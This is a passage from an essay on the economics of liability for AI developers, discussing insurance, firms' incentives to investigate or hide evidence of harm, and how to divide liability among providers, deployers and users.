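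A low chance of being sued has a similar effect. If victims recover only half the time, a liability of 36 works like one of 18, and the firm launches above 67%. Courts could correct this by doubling the damages, but only if the firm could pay them.

Earlier research that Henry and colleagues cite finds that combining liability with regulation before launch improves welfare when firms may escape lawsuits, and that the combination is best when firms differ in wealth. Requiring firms to carry insurance would help victims get paid, but it would preserve the incentive to test only if insurers charged less for well-tested products. If a disaster caused losses greater than any developer's assets, higher court-awarded damages would not strengthen that incentive, and the case for requiring approval before release is much stronger.

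### Evidence that stays hidden

Henry and colleagues assume that everyone sees the test results. They consider this reasonable for drugs because companies have to disclose clinical trial results. AI developers can often keep their test results private, and they can also choose not to look for a problem.

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, analyse a firm that must take resources away from development to investigate possible harms. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on sale and can fine the firm only with proof of harm. If a product may stay on sale while its harm is unknown, the firm gains nothing from finding evidence that could lead to a fine. If the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown, evidence might allow the product to stay on sale. But the fines that would make the regulator act efficiently in this case are so high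 that they take all the firm's profit, so the firm again has no reason to investigate.

Figueroa and colleagues suggest limiting the fines in the second case, so that a firm that investigates can still make a profit. They also find that whoever can investigate at lower cost should do most of the investigating. Their analysis mainly concerns products that are hard to change, such as asbestos. An AI developer may have more reason to investigate, because it can sometimes fix a fault it finds and keep selling the model.

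Even a developer that wants to know whether its AI has caused harm may miss the evidence. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. If evidence is hidden or missing, higher liability may do little by itself. Rules that require developers to run tests, keep records and share the results with an outside body would make both liability and withdrawal orders more effective.

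### Several parties who can each prevent harm

In the analysis by Henry and colleagues, only the firm's decisions affect safety. With AI, the deployer can also take precautions, such as keeping a backup. The best allocation of liability depends on which precautions each party can take.

Gans has since examined the liability of companies that sell AI to attackers, defenders and ordinary users. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) gives his main results. Compensating the target of an attack makes it defend itself less and increases attackers' profits. With a single AI provider and fixed access to cybersecurity uses, partial liability can be justified, but full liability cannot if the service is worth providing. If the law requires every provider to install safeguards that preserve productive uses, liability has no added benefit. Without such a requirement,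 strong competition can lead a provider to remove its safeguards if liability is too low.

These results are a reason to leave a deployer with part of a loss it could have prevented. They are a much weaker reason to deny compensation to a patient or car renter who could not have taken precautions, because compensating those people in full would not make them less careful. The companies could still divide the cost according to what each could have done to prevent the harm.
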